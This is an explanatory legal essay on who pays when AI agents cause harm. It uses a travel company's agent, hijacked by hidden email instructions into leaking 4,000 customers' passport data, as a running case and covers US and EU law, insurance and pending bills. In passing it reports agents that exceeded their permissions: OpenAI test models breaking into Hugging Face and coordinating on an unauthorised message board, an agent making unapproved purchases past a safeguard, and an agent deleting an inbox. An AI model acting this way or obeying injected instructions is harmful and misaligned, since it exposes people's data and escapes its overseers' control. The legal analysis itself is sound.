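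In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) is less worried and compares the problem to medical malpractice, where courts have long had to decide whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, adds that courts can often infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. This seems right for the travel company's leak. Even without knowing why the model followed the email's instructions, a court can see that the agent had access it did not need.

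### Loss that American courts may not recognise

The customer has bought a new passport, spent two days dealing with banks, and worries about what the thief will do. American negligence law generally does not compensate purely economic loss, which is financial loss without personal injury or property damage. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents away, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) because the company had no special relationship with them that created a duty to protect their income.

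Judges disagree about how this rule applies to stolen data. In 2014 a federal court in San Diego used it to dismiss negligence claims over a breach of Sony's PlayStation Network. In 2020 another judge of the same court let a claim against Solara, a medical supplies company, go ahead because the victims' lost time and anxiety were more than economic loss. It may therefore help the customer's claim to describe her sleepless nights as well as her expenses. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries caused by AI models, which implies that claimants can't rely on such a duty today.

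In federal court, she must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court allowed only those 1,853 people to claim damages for the false marking. No outsider had seen the error in the other people's files, and the risk that someone might see it was not enough for damages.

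The customer is in a better position to sue because a thief has already taken her data. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), the federal appeals court in New York accepted that exposing a person's name and Social Security number to an unauthorised outsider was a concrete injury. If the agent had read all 4,000 records but sent none out, *TransUnion* would be a much more serious obstacle to her claim.

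Companies raise these objections early. In *Woodard v. OpenAI and Mixpanel*, customers sued after criminals stole data from Mixpanel, an analytics firm that OpenAI used. The case did not involve a hijacked agent. Alston & Bird report that OpenAI asked the court to send the claims to individual arbitration under its terms of use, and Mixpanel argued that the customers lacked standing. The plaintiff dropped the suit in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026). An arbitration clause in the travel company's booking terms could prevent its American customers from suing together. The start-up would find it harder to rely on such a clause because it has no contract with them.

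### Why the agent's act counts as the company's

An AI agent has no legal personality, so the customer cannot sue it. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li summarises an essay by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that AI agents lack intentions and that the law should therefore hold responsible the people or companies they act for. In agency law, an agent acts for a principal. A company that uses software is in much the same position as a principal, even though the software cannot consent to act for anyone.

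A Canadian tribunal dealt with a simple version of the problem in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court took a similar view of Google's AI search summaries in June 2026, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Both cases were about false information, but it would be odd if companies were not also liable when their software exposes a customer's data.

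The travel company might argue that the hijacked agent had stopped acting for it. A similar argument succeeded in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), where an employee with a grudge had put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held that his employer was not liable for his act because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. A hijacked agent has no such motive. It is more like an employee who falls for a fraudulent email while trying to do the job, and employers are ordinarily liable for that kind of mistake.

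*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the supplier instead. Workday provides software that screens job applicants, and Derek Mobley alleges that it discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. In May 2025 the court certified the case as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated. Frankfurt Kurnit considers the case significant because it suggests that an AI supplier can be directly liable alongside its customer. But American discrimination laws expressly cover an employer's agents, and the customer in San Diego can't rely on similar wording in a claim against the start-up.

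### The defence that California has removed

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars the defendant from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law's definition of AI closely resembles the EU's and clearly includes agents (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

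AB 316 does not create a claim, so the customer still has to prove negligence or another wrong. It also leaves most defences in place. The travel company could argue that the leak was unforeseeable, that its conduct did not cause her loss, or that the start-up should bear part of the blame. It could also blame the attacker, who gave the instructions. AB 316 therefore makes little difference to a hijacking. It matters more when an agent does something nobody told it to do, such as logging in with a password it found in an old email, because the company could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own.

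Srinivasan, writing on a Berkeley law journal's blog, objects that AB 316 assumes a single agent and does not specify which company loses the defence when agents from three companies interact. The statute appears to remove the defence for every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI. Her concern about proof is more serious. If a chain of agents leaves an incomplete record, a court can hardly divide the blame, and the customer may be unable to show whose agent caused the leak.

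### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" from an infringement a right to compensation. The customer can claim under it even though she lives in California, because the travel company is established in Dublin. She would normally have to sue in Ireland.

To get compensation, the customer has to show an infringement, actual damage and a causal link. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that an infringement alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), on the hacking of the Bulgarian tax agency, is closer to her case. The Court held that fear that criminals will misuse stolen data can itself be damage if the national court finds the fear well founded. In *MediaMarktSaturn*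 (2024), a shop had handed a shopper's documents to the wrong person and recovered them within half an hour. The Court held that a purely hypothetical risk was not enough if the other person never learned what the documents said. In the customer's case, the passport numbers went to somebody who set out to steal them, so her fear should count as damage.

Her task is easier than in negligence because the travel company bears the burden of proof on security. It escapes liability only if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the damage. Proving that an attacker stole the data is not enough if poor security made the theft possible.

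The start-up is liable as a processor if it broke the GDPR's duties for processors, which include security, or ignored the travel company's lawful instructions. The model developer could be liable on the same basis if the records passed through its servers, but it would say that its security worked and that the company using its model had connected it carelessly. Article 82 makes each company that is responsible for the damage liable for all of it. The customer can collect the full amount from the travel company, which can then recover the other responsible companies' shares.

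Awards are usually small. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that about 100 euros would be appropriate for losing control of data that outsiders had collected from Facebook. In *Kaminski v Ballymaguire Foods* (2023), an Irish court awarded 2,000 euros to a worker whose employer had misused camera footage of him. If all 4,000 customers claimed successfully, the travel company would owe 400,000 euros at the German amount or 8 million euros at the Irish one. Few people would hire a lawyer for 100 euros, though, so the actual cost depends on whether an organisation brings a representative action for many customers.

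### Fixed damages for the Californians

California's Consumer Privacy Act lets consumers claim damages without having to put a value on their worry. If a thief takes certain unencrypted data, such as names with passport numbers, because a business failed to maintain reasonable security, each affected consumer can claim $107 to $799 per incident or their actual losses, whichever is greater. Those amounts apply throughout 2026, and the state adjusts them for inflation in January of every odd-numbered year.

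| 1,000 Californians | Per person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $107 | $107,000 |
| Maximum | $799 | $799,000 |

When choosing an amount in this range, a court considers how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful, and how wealthy the company is. The travel company connected its agent carelessly but did not ignore a warning, so an amount well below the maximum seems likely.

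Before claiming the fixed sum, the customer must give the company 30 days' written notice. The company can avoid paying that sum if it actually cures the violation, but under the statute, improving security after a breach is not a cure, and a stolen passport number cannot be made secret again. Defendants can generally move a class action to federal court only if the claims total more than $5 million. The fixed sums here total far less, so the case would probably stay in state court, where *TransUnion* does not apply.

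The travel company's best argument may be that the statute requires "unauthorized access and exfiltration, theft, or disclosure", and it had authorised its agent to read the database. That argument would probably fail for the same reason it fails against the duty to report the leak. Federal judges have also let claims proceed against companies whose own websites passed customers' data to advertisers, even though no hacker was involved. The start-up is harder to hold liable under this statute, which penalises a "business" for breaching its own duty. The start-up handles the data for the travel company, and its revenue may be too low for it to count as a business at all.

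### Whether a leaky agent is a defective product

Product liability would let the customer sue the start-up without proving it was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. If the start-up supplied this version of its agent earlier, the 1985 directive still applies, which does not clearly cover software.

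The new directive covers software however it is delivered, including over the internet. The start-up could perhaps avoid the Cyber Resilience Act by withdrawing its app and offering the agent only through a website, but it could not avoid the directive that way. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. If a product does not meet mandatory safety requirements, the court presumes that it is defective. From December 2027, a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help a claimant show that the agent is defective without access to its code.

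An attacker's involvement, such as the preamble's example of an outsider exploiting a weakness in a product's cybersecurity, does not reduce the maker's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. The model developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component, but it has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished agent. In the travel company's case, the start-up's permissive settings would be a good basis for that defence. Srinivasan describes a related difficulty in American product law. Its rules on components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts beforehand, but an agent can select another company's agent partway through a task.

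The directive does not cover free and open-source software if nobody develops or supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Hobbyists who improve OpenClaw in their spare time are therefore not liable under it. A company that builds OpenClaw into a product it sells is liable for defects in the whole product, including the open-source parts.

Although the directive makes it much easier to sue over insecure software, the customer would probably still recover nothing under it, because it excludes the most common harm from a leak. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. The agent only copied her passport number, so it did not destroy or corrupt any data. The preamble adds that privacy infringements and purely economic losses should not by themselves create liability under the directive. She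 could claim if the leak caused a medically recognised psychological illness, or if a personal agent had deleted her family photographs and she had no easy way to restore them.

American law is less settled on whether software is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed it as a service, which places it outside strict product liability. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about its design. Frankfurt Kurnit expect similar claims that an agent lacked adequate guardrails or did not ask for approval before a high-stakes action. A court would then ask whether a safer design was feasible, and the travel company's customer could easily identify one. However, American product liability also generally excludes purely economic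 loss, so it would help her little more than the European directive would.

### How contracts move the loss

The customer can sue whichever company is easiest to sue and leave the companies to argue about who ultimately pays. An expert quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* compares this to a homeowner who sues a shop over a faulty product, and the shop then sues the manufacturer. Frankfurt Kurnit thinks many of the first major disputes over agents may be between businesses and their suppliers.

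Suppose the travel company pays all 4,000 customers 100 euros each, and a court considers the start-up half responsible. Unless the two companies had agreed otherwise, the start-up would owe the travel company 200,000 euros. But software suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees of the previous 12 months. If the start-up's contract had such a limit and those fees were 30,000 euros, the start-up would bear 30,000 euros of the loss and the travel company 370,000.

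The travel company could have asked for an indemnity (a promise to cover its losses) with a higher limit for data leaks. The start-up might have agreed on condition that an employee approves every export of customer data. That condition would move the loss back to the travel company if staff switched the approvals off. Frankfurt Kurnit expects such conditions from suppliers to become common. The start-up would try to recover its payment from the model developer, but it would probably have accepted the developer's standard terms, with a similar limit and a statement that customers must test the model for their own purposes.

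An indemnity also protects the travel company only if the company that gives it can pay. A start-up facing claims from twenty customers over the same weakness could go bankrupt, so the travel company should ask whether the start-up is insured. Li, an actuary, describes an agent that leaks credentials as a matter for cyber insurance, but says insurers have not settled how to price such risks, partly because records of what an agent did are often sparse.

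The start-up can't use its contract with the travel company to reduce what it owes the customer under Article 82, and the Product Liability Directive forbids makers from excluding or limiting their liability to injured people. Frankfurt Kurnit adds that courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent in practice.

### Lawsuits over the July 2026 intrusions

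The first major suits over harmful acts by autonomous agents concern OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during testing. The defendant is easier to identify than in the travel company's case because no outside attacker instructed the models, and one company developed, deployed and supervised them. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), Clyde & Co expects responsibility to remain with whoever develops, deploys or controls such a system.

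Hugging Face would be the obvious plaintiff, but its chief executive has said he has no plans to sue. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on California's computer crime law and cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

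Normally, only the owner of a computer or its data can sue for damages under that computer crime law. LASST is therefore using California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge unlawful business practices that caused them to lose money or property. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to the incident (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar kind of loss from a doctors' association in 2023. Private plaintiffs can't get damages under the Unfair Competition Law, so LASST is asking for a court order to prevent OpenAI from causing more intrusions.

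Intent will be difficult to prove. The computer crime law punishes someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission. AB 316 stops OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted on their own, but LASST still has to show that somebody at OpenAI knew. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", meaning they suspected the truth and avoided learning it. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has a similar requirement. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company could be liable under that Act when the intruder is an autonomous agent. No court has decided how to find intent in such a case. OpenAI did intend its models to hack something, which helps a plaintiff, but the intended targets were practice targets.

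California sued OpenAI in November on grounds that depend less on intent. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, an activity that interferes with the rights of the community. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The dates of those incidents matter because AB 316 allows OpenAI to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. That argument would be very weak if dozens of them happened before July, but later incidents would be little evidence of what OpenAI should have expected at the time.

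According to the complaint, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. Whether it ignored them or missed them could matter in both suits. Missing a sign may be careless, but ignoring it is much closer to the wilful blindness that LASST has to prove. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's response that the state's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI".

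Other states are also investigating. In August Alabama issued a subpoena over what the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls a "complete lack of oversight". Penalties from such cases normally go to the state, so people whose data was on a hacked server would have to bring their own claims. They would face the same problems of standing and economic loss as the travel company's customer.

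### The routes compared

The table applies to the customer in San Diego, on the assumption that the start-up hosts the agent.

| Route | Possible defendants | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Travel company; start-up; less likely the model developer | Purely economic loss; proving causation; duty to a stranger; standing in federal court |
| GDPR, Article 82 | Travel company; start-up; model developer if it handled the records | Suing in Ireland; showing a well-founded fear or other damage; small awards |
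| California Consumer Privacy Act | Travel company | Showing that security was unreasonable; possible arbitration clause |
| Product Liability Directive | Start-up; possibly the model developer | A leak alone is not compensable damage; applies only to products supplied after December 9, 2026 |
| American product liability | Start-up; possibly the model developer | Software may not be a product; purely economic loss |
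| Computer crime laws | Attacker; in the test intrusions, the model developer | Identifying the attacker; proving a company's knowledge or intent |

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a company must compensate people whose data its hijacked agent leaked. The suits against OpenAI concern actions taken without instructions and are at an early stage. Most American class actions over data breaches settle, so the first claim over a hijacked agent may well settle too, without a ruling on how much care the company should have taken.

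## Should makers of agents be liable without proof of fault, and what else is proposed?

In most of her possible claims, the customer in San Diego must show that a company was careless, neglected a security duty or sold a defective product. Some lawyers and lawmakers would remove that requirement by making companies strictly liable for harm their agents cause.

### What each rule does to a firm's decisions

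Suppose the start-up could add a safeguard to its agent for 200,000 euros a year. The safeguard would eliminate a 5% yearly chance of a leak that costs the people affected 3 million euros, which is an average loss of 150,000 euros a year. Under Learned Hand's formula, leaving it out is not negligent, because the safeguard costs more than the average loss it would prevent. If the leak happens, the victims bear the 3 million euro loss themselves.

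Under strict liability, the start-up would have to pay the 3 million. It would still not buy the safeguard, because the safeguard costs 200,000 euros a year and would save it an average of 150,000. Strict liability therefore compensates the victims in this case without making the agent more secure.

Strict liability could, however, change how widely the start-up sells the agent. The economist Steven Shavell made this point about accidents in general in 1980. Say the agent earns the start-up 100,000 euros a year before the cost of any leak. Under negligence, the start-up keeps selling it, although the average harm to other people is greater than the profit. Under strict liability, it would lose an average of 50,000 euros a year, so it would have to raise the price, stop selling to customers with sensitive data, or withdraw the agent. In negligence cases, courts usually consider how carefully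 a firm acted, and seldom whether it should have sold so much of a lawful product.

Other figures give other results.

| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Effect on a 3 million euro loss | Average yearly saving | Does the firm buy it? | Average loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Chance falls from 5% to 0 | 150,000 | No, under either rule | 150,000: victims bear it under negligence, the firm under strict liability |
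| 100,000 | Chance falls from 5% to 0 | 150,000 | Yes, under both rules | None |
| 200,000 | Chance falls from 10% to 0 | 300,000 | Yes, under both rules | None |
| 100,000 | Chance falls from 5% to 1% | 120,000 | Yes, under both rules | 30,000: victims bear it under negligence, the firm under strict liability |

A safeguard that costs 200,000 euros and removes the whole risk is worth buying once the yearly chance of a leak passes about 6.7%. The two rules lead to the same precaution in every row, but only because the table assumes that courts know these figures, that victims can prove their case and that the firm can pay. Much of the argument over agents is about whether those assumptions hold.

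### Proving fault

The start-up is negligent if it leaves out the safeguard that costs 100,000 euros and saves 150,000. But if only half of the victims of a careless leak can prove negligence, the start-up would pay an average of 75,000 euros a year, so going without the safeguard would be cheaper. If strict liability raised the victims' success rate to 90%, the average would rise to 135,000 euros and the start-up would buy the safeguard.

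The Future of Life Institute (2026) is promoting a model strict liability law for American states. It argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see", because a few developers keep the evidence about design, training and safety inside their laboratories. The bill would let victims recover damages without proving negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. It covers only catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, so the leak of 4,000 passport numbers would presumably fall outside it.

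Herbosch thinks that ordinary liability law needs only targeted changes, because AI largely resembles products that courts already deal with. One suggested change is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American makers are liable without proof of carelessness. The travel company's leak supports Herbosch's view, since the main evidence is a list of permissions that any expert could read. The institute's argument is stronger when an agent does something nobody told it to do. For example, an outsider would need OpenAI's own records to show that OpenAI was careless in training the models that broke into Hugging Face.

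A negligence rule can also discourage a company from looking for dangers, because a test that reveals one may later be evidence that the company knew about it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* considers it a big advantage of no-fault liability that a company owes the same amount whether or not it knew. But Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability in general to deter developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and calls liability after the event "in certain respects perverse" when used alone. No-fault liability gives a developer a reason to investigate privately and fix what it finds, but may still deter it from publishing the results, which could help victims trace their losses to its model. Ramakrishnan would have the government or independent experts check developers' work before any harm occurs.

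### Firms that cannot pay

Suppose the start-up owns 1 million euros. It can't lose more than that, so a 5% chance of a 3 million euro leak costs it an average of 50,000 euros a year. It would not spend 100,000 euros on the safeguard under either rule, even though the safeguard is worth the money. Victims who win in court would collect at most a third of their loss.

Strict liability may make this problem worse, because a large company could put a risky agent into a subsidiary with few assets. Commenters on the LessWrong post raised this objection, and one concluded that limited liability "makes this extremely tough". The usual answers are to require insurance or to make a richer company in the chain also liable.

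### Which company should be liable

Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, in *AI Agents & Liability*, start from two questions in existing fault-based law: who can best prevent the harm, and what does reasonable care require? They argue that technical research on autonomy, complexity and adaptability can help courts identify which harms a developer should have foreseen. These questions are hard to answer for agents because different companies can prevent different parts of the same harm. The model developer can train the model to resist hidden instructions, the start-up can restrict the agent's tools, and the travel company can keep the agent out of its customer database.

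The LessWrong post proposes that whoever deploys a model be liable for its actions as if they were the deployer's own. Anthropic would be liable if it ran Claude on Google's computers, Google if it ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own computers, and a private person if they ran DeepSeek at home. Victims would at least know whom to pursue first, and a company couldn't avoid liability by choosing an open model.

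The rule is less clear for the travel company's agent. The developer runs the model on its servers, the start-up supplies the agent, and the travel company uses it, so each could be said to deploy it. Making the developer pay would hold it liable for a connection to a database it did not know about. If the travel company had to pay instead, the developer would have little reason to improve the model's resistance unless customers could measure that resistance and paid more for it.

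The post also extends the rule to criminal law. Where a crime requires intent, a court would judge whether the AI acted with intent, even if nobody at the company did. This responds to a gap described by law professor Gabriel Weil, whom Stanciuc (2026) quotes in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Weil warns that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". But one commenter on the post pointed out that the owner of a dog that bites someone should pay for the stitches, which is very different from treating the owner as an attacker. For compensation, at least, lawmakers could drop the requirement of intent without deciding whether software has any.

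Rossini finds the gaps in liability most serious for model developers. In their defense, these companies can cite their distance from the victim and their contracts. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the model. Anat Lior, quoted by Axios, says the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host and deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

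The start-up and the travel company still seem better choices than the developer to bear liability for the travel company's leak, because no model yet resists every hidden instruction and either company could have limited the damage cheaply. The case for holding the developer liable is much stronger when its model does something harmful that nobody told it to do, since customers can't retrain it.

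### Innovation and open models

The main economic argument against strict liability is that some of an agent's benefits go to people who don't pay for it. Lawfare, an online legal publication, gives the example of self-driving cars, which may prevent more accidents as they improve, while early buyers pay only for the immediate use. Developers can't charge for these future benefits, so imposing liability too readily could delay the benefits.

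If the start-up's agent earns 100,000 euros a year and also gives outsiders benefits worth 80,000, the total of 180,000 exceeds the average harm of 150,000. Strict liability would still lead the start-up to withdraw the agent, because it pays for all the harm and receives only part of the benefit. This is a real loss, but it would be odd to make the people whose passport numbers leak bear it. A government that wanted more agents could subsidise them and leave liability in place.

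Ryan Calo, a law professor interviewed by Axios, thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He adds that liability for negligence can still push companies to improve testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Supporters of more liability hope it will have a larger effect, which the newsletter Hyperdimensional calls a "race to the top" in safety.

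Proposals also differ on who is liable for open models. Under the LessWrong rule, a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is not liable for what others do with it. That protects volunteers and researchers, but a victim may be left with a claim against a hobbyist who has no money. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute treats the developer of a leading model as its manufacturer unless somebody else has substantially altered it. A large company that published such a model could be liable for harm done by unaltered copies. It could not recall them, so it might decide not to publish the model.

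### Compensation without a lawsuit

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability (the stick) with two alternatives. The "carrot" gives companies immunity from lawsuits if they accept outside audits and disclose how their systems work. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a version of this in 2025, which VentureBeat (2025) called the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a transparency requirement. Immunity could reduce the fear of disclosure that worries Ramakrishnan. But if an audit missed something, victims would have given up their claims without getting the protection the audit was meant to provide.

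The "net" is a fund that pays victims quickly without deciding who was at fault. Haykel recounts how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite a safeguard against such purchases. Few people would sue over such a sum, so a fund could compensate losses that never get to court. Its weakness is that it deters carelessness poorly if every company pays the same contribution, because careful companies then subsidise careless ones.

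### When several agents cause the harm together

Hundreds of agents can act together and still leave only one company to sue. The agents involved in the Hugging Face attack were all OpenAI's. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm citing the evaluation group METR, reports that about 700 agents carried out the attack and more than 1,200 used an unauthorised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files.

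The harder case involves agents from different companies. Suppose the start-up's agent asks a booking service's agent to move a group to another hotel. The booking agent requests full guest details, and the first agent sends passport numbers. The booking agent passes everything to a hotel's agent, which posts the guest list on a page it takes to be private. Each step may look reasonable on its own, and no person chose this combination of agents.

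Srinivasan explains why existing doctrines are hard to apply here. An employer is liable for an employee's acts because it authorised the work, but nobody at the start-up authorised the hotel's agent to do anything. Courts also need records to divide a loss among several wrongdoers, and most such systems don't keep them. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry at every handover, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. A verifiable identity for each agent would link the entry to a company. Engineers have already published common formats for such logs, but there is no legal duty to use them.

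Lawmakers would also have to decide who pays, and Srinivasan lists three options. Suppose the customers lose 400,000 euros and a court assigns 50% of the blame to the start-up, 30% to the booking service and 20% to the hotel.

| Rule | Result if the booking service is bankrupt |
|---|---|
| Proportional fault: each company pays only its own share | Customers receive 280,000 euros and lose 120,000 |
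| Joint and several liability: customers can collect everything from any liable company | Customers receive 400,000 euros; the start-up and the hotel absorb the missing 120,000 |
| Presumption against the company whose agent coordinated the task | The start-up pays 400,000 euros unless it can prove that another company should bear the loss |

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would allow joint and several liability along the chain behind a leading model. This protects victims best, but a company with a small share of the blame may have to pay for a much more careless partner. The presumption against the coordinating company gives it a reason to keep good records. A start-up that logged every handover could show what the hotel's agent did, but one that logged nothing would pay. The presumption would also discourage a start-up from letting its agent recruit unknown agents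 mid-task. The drawback is that the coordinating company may be the smallest and poorest in the chain, as the start-up probably is here.

### What insurers do

A company may already have some insurance against an agent's mistakes without knowing it. Besides cyber insurance for leaked credentials, Li mentions professional liability insurance, which could apply if an insurance adjuster's agent sent a binding settlement offer to the wrong person. Both might apply if two agents working together swapped confidential details about their owners' clients. But insurers wrote many of these policies before agents were common, and could dispute whether a large claim is covered when nobody was directing the software.

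Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted what it called an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of professional and management cover. Under such a broad exclusion, the travel company's policy could cover an employee emailing the customer list to a stranger but not its agent doing the same.

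Other insurers sell cover for AI specifically. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that covers losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. The company behind the AIUC-1 certificate insures agents that pass its audit. Such policies give start-ups a direct reason to improve security if insurers charge less for safer agents.

Insurers have little data for setting those prices. Another difficulty, Li points out, is that an agent may behave differently when given the same task again. When an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a Meta researcher, it was not straightforward to work out exactly what the agent had done and why. If a policy pays 3 million euros after a leak, its average yearly cost to the insurer is 30,000 euros when the yearly chance of a leak is 1%, and 300,000 euros when it is 10%. An insurer that can't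 tell which figure is closer will charge a high price, set a low limit or refuse to offer cover.

Agents also tend to fail together. If 500 start-ups rent the same model, one new form of hidden instruction could work against all of them in the same week. Their insurer could then face claims from all of them at once, whereas an insurer of 500 bakeries doesn't expect them all to burn down in the same year.

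Some people would make insurance compulsory, as it is for drivers. Weil has proposed this for developers of dangerous models, and a commenter on the LessWrong post made the same comparison with cars. Compulsory cover would deal with the start-up that has only 1 million euros, but it would also let insurers decide who may sell an agent before they can tell safe agents from dangerous ones. Starting with a modest compulsory amount and requiring companies to report losses to a shared database would limit that problem while the data accumulates.

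### Bills in the US Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. That policy depends on courts holding creators liable, and Weil and others doubt that courts can do so in every case.

As of early December, three major bills on advanced AI were before Congress or in draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They would affect agents to different degrees.

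- The FRONTIER Act, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, sets no binding federal safety standards. The original from July, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes it, centred on audits, incident reports and risk assessments for large developers.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. An approved model could still end up in an agent with access to every record a company holds.
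- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Government evaluators would also test models before developers used them internally, which is when the intrusion at Hugging Face happened.

The SAFE AI draft is therefore the most important of the three for anyone harmed by an agent. Hugging Face would have the clearest claim as a third party. The travel company's customers would find it harder to claim, because a court would first have to decide whether an action ordered by an attacker counts as unintended. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also promises civil penalties, but these normally go to the government. The draft has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it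 became law.

Narrower proposals address liability more directly and differ, as academics do, on whether it should require fault. According to Stanciuc, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold developers liable unless they reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack, which is close to a negligence rule. It would hardly apply to the travel company's agent, which used permissions it already had rather than hacking. Trahan's separate draft, the CLAIM Act, would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, as Nicholas Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It might therefore help the customer in San Diego, depending on whether a start-up that builds an agent on a rented model counts as a developer.

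The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin proposed in 2025, would apply product liability to AI. The definition of AI summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* is broad enough to cover agents, because it includes software making "recommendations, actions, or decisions". Developers could face strict liability claims. A deployer could ask the court to dismiss a claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This rule deals sensibly with bankrupt developers, but it is less fair to a developer whose customer connected the agent carelessly.

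Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would likewise allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, but it would override state rules on AI, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. A draft from Senate negotiators combined a duty of care for AI companies with a similar override, Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. An override could endanger California's AB 316, which stops companies from blaming their AI's autonomy. The three major bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

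These bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October.

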